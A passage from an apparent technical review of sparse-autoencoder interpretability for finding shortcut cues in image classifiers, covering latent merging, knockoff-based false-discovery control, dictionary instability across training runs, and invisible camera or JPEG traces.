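Correlated features can also merge in a dictionary that is large enough, if too few latents are allowed to be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, generated data from 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average. A sparse autoencoder with 11 active latents recovered every feature. When only 5 could be active, every latent was a mixture of features, whereas many latents were still correct with 18.

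With 5 active latents, the mixed dictionary had a reconstruction error of 2.73, lower than the 4.88 for a dictionary made of the true features. Low error is therefore weak evidence that the latents are right. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most sparse autoencoders in common use for language models have too few active latents.

One proposed check for mixed latents needs no labels. Latents that mix several features share components, so their directions are more similar to each other. In toy data, the average similarity between pairs of directions was lowest when the number of active latents was correct. The same check could be run on a vision dictionary before an audit.

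On images, Klotz and colleagues varied the number of active latents from 8 to 128 in a dictionary of 1,024. The latents matched bird attributes best when 16 or 32 were active, and the match fell sharply above that. This fits the idea that there is a right range for the number of active latents, but the experiment didn't measure whether correlated features had merged. Researchers could test that directly by planting a shortcut, varying how often the cue appears with its class, and checking when the cue gets its own latent.

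### Latents that fit a label by chance

In a large dictionary, as in a long list of TCAV concepts, many latents can match a label by chance. If none of 30,000 latents had a real connection to a label, about 1,500 would still pass a test at the 5% level. Klotz and colleagues observed a version of this problem on images, where even untrained dictionaries matched the labels better as their size increased. They therefore subtract the score of an untrained dictionary of the same size from a trained dictionary's score.

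Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applies a statistical remedy called knockoffs. For each latent, the method generates a fake copy that has the same correlations with the other latents but no connection to the label beyond what the real latents carry. A classifier then learns to predict the label from the real and fake latents together. Each latent gets the score

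W = |weight of the real latent| − |weight of its fake copy|

A useless latent is as likely to score below zero as above it, so the number of strongly negative scores gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. The method picks the lowest threshold t for which

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active latents of a small language model on film reviews labelled as positive or negative, using a method meant to keep the expected share of false discoveries below 10%. The method kept 129 latents, which means that at most 11 of the others had equally strong negative scores.

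Some of the other 75% may still carry relevant signal, although Enkhbayar concludes that none do. A latent can fail the test if its signal is weak or if a similar latent takes its place in the classifier. The guarantee is also only approximate in practice, because the fake copies come from a normal distribution, while a sparse latent is zero for most inputs. Limiting the test to the most active latents could also exclude rare cues.

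The method has not been tried on a vision dictionary, but nothing in it is specific to text. It would remove coincidences but would not separate shortcut cues from core features, since both are truly associated with the label. An auditor who wants to know what the classifier uses could run the method on the classifier's predictions instead of the labels. If there are only a few candidate cues, the auditor could edit each one in new images, which would also catch coincidences and would test whether the classifier relies on the cue.

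### Dictionaries that change from run to run

Two people who audit the same network may get different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model, dictionaries with 131,000 latents shared only about 30% of them.

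*Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports severe instability in vision models too. Its remedy is to require every direction in the dictionary to be a weighted average of real activations, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. This makes the directions much more consistent between runs. A relaxed version allows small departures from this constraint and reconstructs activations about as well as ordinary sparse autoencoders.

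The strict version could make shortcuts harder to find, because a cue that never appears without its class couldn't get a direction of its own. In the tench example, the activations are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and no weighted average of them points in the angler's direction, (0, 1). It is an open question whether the relaxed version allows enough room for such a direction.

*Archetypal SAE* also tests whether dictionaries can separate objects in artificial collages. Klotz and colleagues think such scenes may be too simple to evaluate larger dictionaries. A more stable dictionary is easier to check, but stability doesn't show that its latents are correct, since every run could produce the same mixture of concepts. Someone using ordinary sparse autoencoders can train several and pool the candidates.

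### Camera traces that nobody can see

Some cues are invisible to people. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the faint traces that cameras and image processing, such as JPEG compression, leave in pixels. These traces can correlate with what a picture shows. In a large collection of captioned web images, for example, football pictures tend to be taken at a longer focal length than pictures of plots of land.

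To test whether networks learn to use such traces, Stojnić and colleagues recompressed ImageNet with 22 JPEG settings, assigning one setting to each class and varying how often images had their class's setting. As this link grew stronger, a ResNet-50 learned to rely on compression, becoming less accurate on the original test images and more accurate on test images with the same link. It also encoded other traces more strongly, such as resizing and the make of the camera, although the researchers had not linked those to the classes.

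The natural association between JPEG settings and classes in ImageNet is far weaker, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary networks still encoded traces of these settings, and this affected which images they treated as similar. Stojnić and colleagues measured the effect by compressing an image the same way as either examples of its own class or examples of other classes, then comparing how often its nearest neighbour had the right label.

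A latent could respond to such a trace, but a viewer might not be able to tell this from its top-activating images. If a latent responded to long focal lengths, many of its top images might show football, and a person or a language model would probably name it "football" and miss the cue. Zhang and colleagues make the related point that whether a latent seems to stand for one thing depends on the concepts people have words for.

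No one seems to have tested whether a sparse autoencoder's latents pick up traces of image compression or camera settings. Stojnić and colleagues looked for such traces with linear and nearest-neighbour classifiers. One test would be to save the same photographs at several compression levels and record which latents change. Another would be to compare the latents with the camera settings stored in image files. Both can reveal traces that a viewer would miss, but only those that someone has thought to check. Blur, which heatmaps and TCAV failed to detect in the planted-shortcut experiments, would be an easier first test because people can see it.

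The result could depend on the choice of layer. In a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet, the traces became easier to predict through the third of five blocks and then harder. A dictionary trained on the last layer may therefore contain no latent for them. An earlier layer is a better place to look, but many of the traces found there may not affect the classifier's prediction.

### Rival methods on the same shortcut

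At least one study, of seven ImageNet cues, has compared latents with an older method on the same image shortcuts. Switching off one latent per class worked almost as well as SpuFix, the repair based on principal components. But the study compared repairs and did not test whether latents find more cues, as the seven cues had already been found using principal components.

Choi and Lim compared ConceptScope only with methods that look for a classifier's failures. There seem to be no comparable tests against TCAV, SpRAy or CRP. The fair test against TCAV is whether a latent measures a named cue as well as a CAV does. For discovery, the natural comparisons are with SpRAy and principal components. In a blinded test with a planted cue, researchers could count how many candidates a person has to inspect with latents and with each of these two methods before finding the cue.
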